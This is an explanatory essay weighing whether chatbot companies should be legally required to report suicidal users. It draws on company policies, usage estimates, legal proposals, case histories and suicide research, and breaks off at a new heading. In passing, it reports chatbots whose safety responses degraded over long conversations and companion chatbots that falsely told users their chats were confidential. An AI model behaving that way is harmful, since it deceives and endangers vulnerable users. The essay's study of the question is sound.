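# Should AI chatbots report users who express suicidal intent? Arguments, laws and evidence

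## What happens now when someone tells a chatbot they want to die

Some people tell AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini that they want to die. Lawmakers, clinicians, bereaved families and the chatbot companies disagree about what should happen next. The most contested proposal would require the company that offers the chatbot to the public to alert the police, an ambulance service, a parent, a friend chosen by the user, or a crisis counsellor.

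Chatbots today usually respond with sympathy and a helpline number, and leave it to the user to call. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and two researchers who surveyed the leading AI companies in early 2026 knew of none that did.

A reader in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. Find a Helpline, an international directory, lists services elsewhere. If life is in immediate danger, the reader can call the local emergency number.

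### From a passive wish to an attempt

Clinicians distinguish between several states that people often treat as the same in everyday speech. Suicidal ideation can be passive, meaning a wish to be dead without thoughts of acting on it, or active, meaning thoughts of killing oneself. Suicidal intent is a decision to act on such thoughts, often with a plan. Preparation and an attempt may follow. Some people also injure themselves with no wish to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. This differs from suicidal behaviour but is associated with a higher risk of suicide. Company policies tend to group self-injury and suicidal behaviour together as "self-harm".

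Many clinicians structure their assessment with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them a common language for severity. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, used it as the basis for a four-level scale, sorted 516 posts from an online suicide forum by it, and matched each level to the response that a clinician would owe the person:

- "Indicator" covers posts that mention suicide with no sign of personal risk, for example from someone worried about a friend. These people need to know where help is, and nothing more individual than that.
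- "Ideation" covers hopelessness, the feeling of being a burden and vague thoughts of death without a plan. It calls for a direct conversation, a safety plan that clinician and patient write together, and a follow-up appointment, usually without admission to hospital.
- "Behavior" covers active thoughts along with signs such as urgency or access to means. The clinician should evaluate the person promptly, talk about putting the means out of reach and consider more intensive care.
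- "Attempt" covers a recent or imminent attempt, or a goodbye. It is a psychiatric emergency.

One psychiatrist wrote this scale and supplied all the reference ratings. Two colleagues re-rated a sample of 20 posts and never differed from those ratings by more than one level, which is reassuring but limited evidence. The reporting debate does not depend on the exact boundaries, though, because calling emergency services belongs near the top of any such scale, and a person can say a lot to a chatbot about suicide without coming near that level.

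People can also skip steps on the scale. Bereavement or intoxication can move someone from suicidal thoughts to action too quickly for a scheduled appointment to catch. People also move back down the scale as acute distress eases or someone gets through to them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes people who move towards crisis and back within a single conversation. It also lists protective factors, such as close relationships, reasons for living, coping skills, treatment and distance from lethal means. These make an attempt less likely even while suicidal thoughts persist, and other people can strengthen them.

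For this reason, some clinicians doubt that anyone should assign risk levels. A patient rated low risk may soon act on thoughts he never voiced, while one rated high risk may already have calmed down and then be harmed by the institutions that step in. Most proposals for reporting rely on a judgement of imminent risk, meaning that a person may attempt suicide within hours or days unless someone acts. That judgement can be right when a reviewer makes it but wrong by the time a responder arrives.

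### How many users this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI published no head count, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied that percentage to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time to get 1.2 million, the figure most people cite. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. This second estimate doesn't correct the first, because it counts messages instead of people and covers a wider range of statements.

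OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of such conversations and measuring how much of ChatGPT's traffic matched them. It called the result an initial analysis and warned that, because these events are so rare, small differences in method can change the total a lot. OpenAI also has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

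The 1.2 million is therefore an estimate of how many users wrote things that matched a description. Some of them were probably in no danger, and the estimate leaves out people in danger who only hinted or kept silent. The weekly figures can't be added up to get a yearly total, since one person can appear in many weeks.

In a September 2025 interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he feared that as many as 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide and then kill themselves, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. If both numbers were right, and all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million, about one in 800 of those users would die. Neither number is very reliable, and the comparison leaves out attempts that people survive. Still, it suggests that a detection system might flag far more people than the number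 whose deaths a report could prevent.

In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data for its own estimate of more than a million such users a week. If the share has held while ChatGPT has gained users, the true count is now higher. Krishnan and colleagues judge that general-purpose AI services already receive such disclosures on a scale that rivals dedicated crisis services.

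### The range of possible responses

Supportive talk is the least intrusive response, because nobody outside the conversation learns of it. The chatbot acknowledges the distress, refuses to give information that would help with an attempt, and encourages the person to turn to someone they trust. OpenAI has trained its models to do this since early 2023. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company conceded that the training could weaken over a long exchange. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentioned intent, then give an answer many messages later that broke its safeguards. Two months afterwards, OpenAI estimated reliability at over 95% in long test conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. In 2026 it reported that work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time had improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases by a further 39%.

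Clinicians disagree about what the chatbot should write. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors to judge whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

A crisis referral points the user to a helpline or another service. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and Find a Helpline in most other places. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, a separate small AI model scans conversations on Claude's website and triggers a banner with local helplines. Testers from Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, could call or text 988 directly from Claude. Claude kept responding safely when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

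The user still decides whether to make contact, and the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that people can easily ignore these messages. A referral can also lead to the police through the crisis line itself. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* says that some crisis lines make exceptions to confidentiality when a caller is in immediate, clear danger, although the person answering will try to work with the caller before involving emergency services. A trained human who has spoken to the caller makes that decision under the crisis line's own rules.

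In a warm handoff, the service connects the user directly to a human helper instead of only giving a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. Those handoffs were between human providers, and Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can make one. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to connect users with mental health experts and make it easier to message an emergency contact or call a hotline.

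In human review, someone working for the operator reads the conversation and judges how serious it is. Companies use it because automated systems may pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) puts it. Its place in the order is debatable, because some users would mind a stranger reading their messages more than a friend getting a short note, but the note is normally worth sending only after a review.

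An alert to a parent or a trusted contact brings in someone who knows the user. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes a short notice sent to one person whom an adult user has named in advance. OpenAI also offers notifications to parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, but testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly and received no alerts.

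A report to emergency services or the police is the most intrusive response. It can lead to a welfare check, in which police or other responders visit to see whether the person is safe. That can lead to an involuntary hold, in which the person is detained in hospital for psychiatric assessment without their consent. Crisis services use the term "active rescue" for sending police or an ambulance to someone at imminent risk, with or without their agreement.

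### What "mandated reporting" means in this debate

In the United States, "mandatory reporting" usually refers to child abuse. State laws require members of certain professions, including teachers and doctors, to tell the authorities when they suspect that someone is abusing a child. AI companies already make similar reports about child sexual abuse material. When OpenAI identifies such material or child endangerment on its services, it sends a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit that reviews these reports and forwards them to law enforcement. A report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the victim. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for January to June 2026.

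Large operators can evidently report users to an outside body in great numbers. But the comparison with suicide is weaker than it looks, because reports of abuse material are based on illegal content the company possesses and protect a third person. A report about suicidal intent would be based on a prediction of what the user may do, and it would name the person it was meant to protect.

For chatbots and suicide, mandated reporting means that the law requires the operator to tell an authority, such as the police, an emergency service or a public body, what it has learned about a user. People often confuse this with two other kinds of rule. A duty to protect requires reasonable steps to prevent a foreseen harm, and telling an authority is only one of the steps that might satisfy it. Permitted disclosure allows a company to share confidential information in an emergency but does not require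 it to.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, to refer suicidal users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also send the state annual reports on how they run their services, but these reports will not identify suicidal users.

### What the companies do about the police

OpenAI has been the most explicit about its policy. In August 2025 it wrote that human reviewers might refer a case to law enforcement if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect the privacy of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. Its position on teenagers began to shift within weeks. Altman called it "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about minors in danger when their parents could not be reached,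 though he added that the policy was not final. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI then announced that it was working out when to contact law enforcement or other emergency services, for example when there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent. By October, in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it promised to share only the information that "parents or emergency responders" needed to protect a teenager.

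OpenAI's published policy for adults still treats self-harm differently from threats to others. In April 2026 the company wrote that it notifies law enforcement of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For self-harm, it described offering local crisis resources, encouraging users to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, directing them to seek emergency help themselves. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from a company announcement about preventing violence, that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes, so the total does not show whether any of the referrals concerned users who were a danger only to themselves.

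Saltz and Leibowicz made the widest comparison, gathering the public policies of six developers as of February 2026: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They wrote that human teams sometimes reviewed threats users made against themselves, but that to their knowledge no company escalated suicide or self-harm cases to law enforcement or to direct human support. That caveat is warranted, because they worked mostly from what companies chose to publish, and the OpenAI statement they cite, from August 2025, predates the company's plans for teenagers.

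Anthropic's position is spread across several documents. Its published suicide and self-harm protocol describes automatic detection, supportive replies and the helpline banner, and does not mention the police. The protocol also refers to internal procedures for concerns that reach the company in other ways, such as a report from another user, and for judging how specific and imminent the danger is. It does not say what staff may do after making that judgement, so it neither promises nor rules out a call to emergency services. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the company does not send their conversations to the helplines.

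Google and Meta have published less on this question. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, when Google's filters judge that a message to Gemini very probably concerns suicide or self-harm, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. They found that Meta's policies mostly addressed outside developers who build products on its Llama models. Meta supplied a tool that classifies suicide and self-harm content, and let each developer decide whether to turn on blocking or banners. A law requiring reports would have to specify whether it binds the company that made the model or the one that runs the chatbot. Character.AI, a well-known maker of companion chatbots, was not among the six developers compared, so the finding about the police is weak evidence about its practice.

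Separate rules apply when the authorities contact the company first, for instance because they already believe that someone is in danger. Anthropic normally requires valid legal process before it gives a government any user's data, but makes an exception for an emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death, if providing the information quickly may avert it. OpenAI counted 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. Meta's terms, as collected by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, don't depend on a request. They allow Meta to share information with law enforcement or others when it believes this is reasonably necessary to prevent death or imminent harm. That would cover a suicidal user, but the terms don't require Meta to tell anyone.

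## The case for requiring reports to authorities

People who want a legal duty to report object to leaving the choice to companies such as Meta. They argue, roughly, that a company sometimes knows a user is in grave danger, sometimes when nobody else does, and could alert someone with little burden to itself. They believe that anyone who knows of such a danger and can do something about it should act, and that the law should require companies to do so because they won't reliably do it voluntarily.

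### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. The previous autumn, she had developed anxiety and trouble sleeping, then depression, along with physical symptoms her doctors were still trying to explain. She was living with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and seeing a therapist. Five months after her death, her best friend looked through her laptop and found a long record of conversations with ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described them in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025).

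Much of the log concerns recipes and job applications, but Rottenberg had also given ChatGPT a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Reiley recalled in RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note* that the prompt included the words "do not betray my confidence". Around early November, Rottenberg wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but didn't want to because of what it would do to her family. She also said she was not being truthful with her human therapist and had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT urged her to reach out to someone straight away.

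ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the standard response, a crisis referral, and left it to her to seek help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the nearly 1,800 pages of chat logs that Reiley shared, quotes a reply that recommended a therapist, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. This contradicts a Scripps News report that ChatGPT appeared to have obeyed an instruction not to refer Rottenberg to outside help.

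In mid-December Rottenberg phoned her parents and told them she had considered taking her own life, though people often tell the story as if no human ever knew. Her parents drove to West Virginia to fetch her, and she persuaded them that the moment had passed. For about five weeks before the call, her plan existed only in her own mind and in a company's records. After the call, her parents knew she had been suicidal, but not that she had set a date weeks earlier. An alert in November might have involved them sooner, and one in January might have made them doubt her reassurances.

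Reiley's conclusions are more careful than the arguments others base on them. In The New York Times she asked whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened, and wrote that this might have helped keep her daughter alive. She added that nobody can know whether hospital treatment would have saved her. In 2026 she told Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, that a clear, explicit plan should trigger a different kind of response, perhaps outside help. She thought this change would require legislation, because companies would not volunteer for anything that slowed their growth. She was unsure who should learn of the plan, saying "I just don't know what the answer is", and noted that people confide in chatbots partly because a chatbot can't "rat them out".

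Reiley also believes that ChatGPT made her daughter's secrecy easier, although she accepts that nobody can tell whether Rottenberg would otherwise have confided in a person. People hid suicidal plans long before chatbots existed. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), a reply to Reiley's essay, the writer recalls a suicide note she wrote to her parents decades ago, at 25, which they never had reason to read. She told them she had deliberately kept her plans secret because she didn't want anyone to feel they should have been able to stop her. The argument for reporting requires only that a person who hides a plan from everyone may now leave it in writing with a company, whether or not chatbots cause secrecy.

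### From knowing to having to act

When software matches a message to a description of suicidal planning, it produces a flag, but the company knows about the danger in the ordinary sense only once an employee has read the conversation. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges in a lawsuit that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and never restricted it. If that is true, Google had plenty of warning in its systems, but the flags alone don't show whether anyone at Google understood that Gavalas was in danger.

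Sam Altman has estimated that 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. According to Fortune (2025), he started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT. This guess about the population doesn't count warnings that OpenAI received. Altman still drew a moral conclusion from it: "Maybe we could have been more proactive."

The premise about cost is the easiest to support if it refers only to the company's costs. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process that already includes nearly every step a report would need. Software flags a conversation about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the person they have named, and a small team of trained people reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the named person a short message,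 and sending it to the authorities instead would cost the company very little.

Reviewing everyone would cost more than Trusted Contact, which covers only the adults who have signed up. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million users a week implied by OpenAI's estimate, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI could pay for that, but opponents of reporting focus mostly on the harm an alert may do to the user.

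It is easier to argue that a company able to prevent harm has an ethical duty to act than that it has a legal one under American law. In *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that people normally have no legal duty to prevent harm done by their friends or adult relatives. Courts make exceptions for certain relationships, and they expect reasonable care from anyone whose own conduct may help someone do harm. Volokh worries about where a wider duty would end. If chatbot companies must report dangerous users, carmakers might also have to report drivers who seem drunk, and makers of smart speakers might have to report sinister questions.

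Supporters can answer that a chatbot company is not a bystander, because it built the product users confide in and profits from its use. Reiley compares chatbots to other consumer products that people used for something other than their stated purpose, with harmful results, until lawmakers or courts stepped in. This argument shows that the company owes its users something, but leaves open whether that includes calling the police.

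Supporters of required reporting also claim that voluntary measures are too weak. Trusted Contact, the most ambitious of these measures, is a fair test of that claim. When NPR journalists looked for it in September 2026, a new user saw no mention of it at sign-up, and ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins public health school, told NPR that the feature was "kind of a small step in the right direction" and that a user can bypass it by opening a second account.

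Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) adds that companies can quietly drop a voluntary commitment when it no longer suits them. The advocacy group says large AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but its technology will probably remain in use under licence, and the group points out that no federal law requires whoever runs it to test for child safety. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026) reports that where states do legislate, AI companies are pushing for wording that would exempt some of their key products.

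All this makes a decent case for having a law but does little to show which law would be best. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to design chatbots with reasonable care for minors, which is different from reporting users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws, which concentrate on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, handling crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Someone could accept every complaint about voluntary policies and still prefer a law requiring companies to offer Trusted Contact to every new user.

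### Anat Lior's narrow duty to warn

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, turns the argument into a specific legal proposal in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026). She starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that obliges a therapist to take reasonable steps when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Lior reads the ruling to mean that someone who has special knowledge of a serious danger, and some responsibility for the person who poses it, can have a duty to protect. She thinks AI companies sometimes have such knowledge. Her main example is the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had already banned the shooter from ChatGPT without telling the police.

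Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (May 2026) proposed a duty to report that would apply once an automated system had flagged a user's behaviour and humans had reviewed it. The duty could at first cover only the most serious and credible threats.

The double trigger ties the duty to conversations that companies already single out, so nobody has to read everyone's messages. It also defines what it means for the company to have known, because a named employee will have read the conversation and made a decision. A court can then ask the ordinary negligence question of whether the company knew of the danger and did enough about it, and put off the harder question of whether a chatbot counts as a defective product.

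Lior also argues that privacy is less of an obstacle to reporting for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns someone breaks a strict duty of confidentiality. AI companies have much weaker duties, at least in the United States, so the law would have less to override in requiring them to disclose. This is right about current law, but the law could change. Many people think privacy protection should be stronger, and Altman has asked for legal protection for chatbot conversations similar to that for talks with a doctor or lawyer. If lawmakers granted it, this argument would lose much of its force.

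Lior acknowledges the difficulties. Reviewers are not clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence badly. With hundreds of millions of users, a small error rate produces many false alarms. Because the duty depends on knowledge, a company might also cut back its monitoring to avoid learning anything that obliges it to act. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. They may well do so when a company switches off a working monitoring system, but a start-up that never built one is a harder case, unless another law, such as California's rule on crisis referrals, already requires it to detect suicidal users.

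### When the only person at risk is the user

Lior designed the duty mainly to address violence against others, but in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* she also sees reasons to extend it to self-harm. Warnings would go to the authorities or to designated family members, depending on the user's age and circumstances. She also suggests that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact.

Someone warned that a stranger intends to attack her can lock the door, leave town or call the police. A suicidal user, by contrast, already knows about the danger, so the alert has to go to somebody else, who must then do something to or for the user, possibly against the user's wishes. The alert's benefit depends on what that person does.

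Reporting suicidal intent also needs a different justification from reporting a threat against someone else. In a case like *Tarasoff*, the person making the threat loses privacy to protect someone who never agreed to the risk. In a suicide case, the person who loses privacy is also the one being protected, so supporters have to defend overriding an adult's wishes for that adult's own sake. Their best reply is that suicidal people are often ambivalent about dying and that acute crises pass. Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her plan and, in the same message, said she did not want to carry it out. An alert could have helped her avoid doing so. But she also wrote that she did not intend to tell anyone, so a company would have had to decide which of her statements to respect.

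One difficulty Lior describes is that when users talk about violence, the possible victim is often impossible to identify. This is rarely a problem when users talk about suicide, because the person at risk is normally the account holder, although some users are asking on behalf of a friend or writing fiction.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in a quarter, but it estimates that over a million users show possible suicidal planning or intent every week. Reviewers would have to discard nearly all of those cases to keep reports near the current total. A reporting duty would mostly write existing practice into law for violence, but for suicide it would create a new system on a far larger scale.

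### How far the comparison with a therapist holds

Much of the public case for reporting points to a double standard between health professionals and chatbots. MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences* reports the concern of Northeastern University researcher Annika Schoene that health professionals are legally obliged to act when a patient expresses suicidal thoughts, while chatbots are not. Therapists' actual legal duties vary by state, but the comparison is still worth testing because a therapist who breaks a confidence has several things that a chatbot company lacks.

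A therapist can examine the patient. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, said she would first ask a suicidal patient about the suicidal thoughts, including when they came that day and what had happened just before. ChatGPT made no such assessment. Supporters can answer that a company could program a chatbot to ask those questions when someone mentions a plan, and a reviewer would then have the answers. But the user can lie or stop answering, and a reviewer can't see the user's face or hear their voice.

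The therapist has also accepted responsibility for a patient, who has agreed to the terms. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, describes how therapists explain at the outset when they must break confidentiality, including when a patient expresses suicidal intent. Chatbot companies don't offer a comparable explanation, and some companion chatbots have falsely told users that their chats were confidential. Most operators deny that they provide therapy. Character.AI, for example, told Hepburn that its characters were for entertainment and storytelling.

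Reiley finds that denial unconvincing, since companionship includes confiding. It looks weaker still when the product has introduced itself to the user as "your personal therapist", as ChatGPT did to Rottenberg. A company could also fix the lack of agreement by telling users before they start which statements it will pass on, and to whom. But users may then hide their plans from the chatbot. Rottenberg's case best shows why someone should have known, but it also illustrates this risk. She hid her plan from her therapist, who could have acted, and Reiley suspects that fear of hospital was one reason.

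The operator may know a useful amount about a user's history, even without medical records. It learns of earlier suicide attempts only if the user mentions them, but it may have months of messages written at all hours, while a therapist typically hears from a patient for an hour a week. OpenAI now produces short safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.93 for safety relevance. The scores measure how well a summary reflects what the user wrote, not whether the user was in danger. Rottenberg's case shows that a person can give a therapist a consistent but misleading account for months.

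The most practical gap is that a therapist usually knows where a patient lives, while a chatbot company may not know where a user is. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether OpenAI would contact the police near its headquarters or near the user, and noted that the second would require the user to share a location. A company could ask for an address in advance, but many people would refuse or give a false one. Lior's emergency contact avoids part of this problem, because a parent or close friend often knows where the person is; Rottenberg, for example, was living in her parents' house.

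These replies only partly close the gap. They make a stronger case for a duty to ask better questions and review carefully than for a duty to predict what a user will do, which even therapists can't do well.

### What a reporting rule would have to settle

MedCity News wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew what mandated reporting by a chatbot would look like. Lior's proposal and OpenAI's existing procedures together provide a partial outline, but lawmakers would still have to decide at least five things.

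A reporting requirement must first define what triggers a report. Reiley would separate "I wish I were dead" from a decision to act on a given day, which matches the clinical distinction between ideation and intent. A narrower rule, limited to imminent risk, might have missed her daughter, Rottenberg, whose message in early November described a plan that was weeks away. A rule covering any stated plan would include her, but also a large share of the million or more users in OpenAI's weekly estimate. For violence, OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing. That flexibility suits a company's internal policy better than a legal duty with penalties.

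Lawmakers would also have to specify who reviews the flags. OpenAI describes its Trusted Contact team as "specially trained people", which could mean psychiatric nurses or content moderators with a week's training. A rule could require a clinician to approve any report to the authorities, though this would cost more and take longer. Lior warns that human oversight of other technologies has tended to weaken over time. Reviewers who see hundreds of flags a day may start approving or dismissing them by habit, so the rule would need a check on their decisions.

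A reporting rule would also have to say who receives the report. "The authorities" could mean police, an ambulance service or a public crisis team, and Lior would allow reports to family members or an emergency contact in some cases. The rule could set an order, as Altman's idea for minors does, with the company trying parents first and contacting the authorities only if it can't reach them. Adults have no obvious equivalent of a parent, so the law would have to choose a default for those who haven't named an emergency contact.

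One fixed deadline for reports would suit neither urgent nor less urgent cases well. OpenAI's target of under an hour sounds suitable for someone who may act that night. If the user plans to act next month, there is time to consult a clinician or have the chatbot ask whom the user would want the company to call. A deadline also needs a starting point. If the clock starts only when a reviewer opens the case, a backlog could delay an urgent report for days without the company breaking the rule.

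Finally, companies will want protection from lawsuits over reports they make in good faith. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* suggests that if the legal risk is too high, chatbot companies could restrict or ban discussion of suicide, as social media companies did under regulatory pressure. Those restrictions pushed people who needed the discussion into places with less support. But if the law protected only the decision to report, companies could be sued for staying silent and not for a mistaken report, so they would report every doubtful case. To avoid that, the law would also have to protect careful, documented decisions not to report.

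## The case against requiring reports to authorities

Most opponents of a reporting duty accept that a company will sometimes know a user is in grave danger, but they object to a law that would make the company tell the state. Some believe an adult should be free to talk about suicide in private. Others worry about the monitoring a duty would entrench, about companies protecting themselves in ways that harm users, or about how police treat certain people in crisis. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

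### An adult's freedom to talk about suicide

The technology-policy blog Techdirt, in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, quotes an anonymous commenter who credits ChatGPT with saving their life. The commenter wrote that what mattered was being able to "openly say I was suicidal and not have someone call the police". This is partly a claim that talking without fear of a police call helps keep people alive, and its relevance depends on whether a reporting rule would stop users from disclosing suicidal thoughts. It is also a moral claim that adults who have broken no law and threaten nobody else should be able to describe how they feel without police coming to the door, even if a reporting rule wouldn't stop anyone from talking.

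For decades, the charity Samaritans has run a helpline based largely on the principle that people have the right to find their own solution. It tells callers, "We won't make decisions for you". Its volunteers cannot see a caller's number, and the charity can send help only if it has information that identifies the person. In *Resolving Ethical Dilemmas in Suicide Prevention*, written before the American network became 988, Mishara and Weisstub said that Samaritans respected a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, whereas American helplines had to send help during an attempt even against the caller's will.

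Samaritans' current policy is less absolute than that description. The charity may tell someone else about any child it is worried about. It may do the same for an adult who cannot make a decision about their own safety, for example because they don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. According to Samaritans' *Our principles*, the charity handled 3,790 safeguarding concerns in a single year and made 1,198 referrals to outside bodies such as the ambulance service or police. Those totals can include abuse and other dangers, so they don't show how often it acted on suicide risk alone. Suicidal thoughts by themselves do not make a caller an "adult at risk" under the charity's *Safeguarding Policy* (Watts, 2023), which bases that definition on a person's need for care and exposure to abuse.

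Other British services have different confidentiality rules. The Listening Place, which offers regular face-to-face support to suicidal people, promises to share what a visitor says only with the visitor's permission. CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy* allows staff to break confidentiality when a person is carrying out a suicide plan and has already given the details that emergency services need. Sophie Rottenberg's message to ChatGPT in early November would not have met that test, because it was about a plan several weeks away.

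The usual reply to the autonomy argument is that a wish to die is often too brief, and too mixed with a wish to live, to count as a settled decision. A study described in the Harvard Gazette (2023) followed 105 adults with a history of suicidal thoughts for 42 days. An app frequently asked them to rate their desire and their intent to kill themselves from zero to ten. Periods of elevated desire appeared to last 9.5 hours on average with less frequent sampling, but 1.4 hours with high-frequency sampling. The paper itself, *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023), reports that periods of elevated intent were even shorter. If someone wants to die for an hour or two and wants to live for most of the week, getting them through those hours arguably respects their wishes better than leaving them alone.

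People who survive a suicidal crisis also tend to stay alive. Seiden's *Where are They now?* traced 515 people who had gone to a single public site in California to kill themselves, along with 184 people who had made attempts elsewhere. About 90% of the study group had not died by suicide or violence, although their suicide rate remained high compared with the general population. Highway patrol officers had stopped the people at the site, according to Speaking of Suicide's *Where Are They Now?* (2013), so the study is directly relevant to the argument for reporting. It is a less exact guide to reports from chatbots, because an officer on the spot can see the danger and reach the person in seconds.

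Larger studies of people treated in hospital support the same conclusion. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014) pooled the results of 177 papers on patients who had harmed themselves, with or without wanting to die, and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year, 3.9% within five years and 4.2% within ten. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* (Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues, 2026) followed 77,647 young people in Sweden after their first hospital-treated episode. Within a year, 0.26% had died by suicide and 8.3% had made what the researchers classed as a suicide attempt, with the highest risk in the first month. Means Matter's *Attempters' Longterm Survival*, a summary from Harvard's school of public health, gives a higher range of 5% to 11% for eventual suicide after a hospital-treated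 attempt, but even the top of that range means about nine in ten do not die by suicide.

These numbers are good evidence against the idea that a person who is stopped from attempting suicide will simply die by suicide later. But follow-up studies only include people who survived. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 366 young people who died by suicide during their first recorded episode, more than the 205 survivors who died by suicide over the next year. Those deaths make preventing a first attempt look more valuable, which strengthens the case for acting early. None of the studies tested whether a report from a third party prevents a first attempt.

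Because crises are brief, reporting may also bring help too late. OpenAI aims to finish its Trusted Contact reviews in under an hour, and responders would then have to find the person. If the worst of a crisis typically passes in an hour or two, many responders would arrive afterwards. The 1.4-hour average comes from people's own ratings of their thoughts, so it doesn't measure the time available before an attempt. Still, it suggests that the reply to the autonomy argument is strongest for brief help that arrives within minutes, and much weaker for detention in hospital.

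Some people live with suicidal thoughts for years. Trans Lifeline, an American peer-support line run by and for transgender people, describes such thoughts as a response to trauma that many of its callers manage. A rule requiring chatbots to report suicidal thoughts could send police to the same person repeatedly, for disclosing thoughts they may have had since adolescence. The follow-up studies support interrupting an attempt that has begun, but I see little in them to justify these repeated visits.

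### Reading and keeping the conversations

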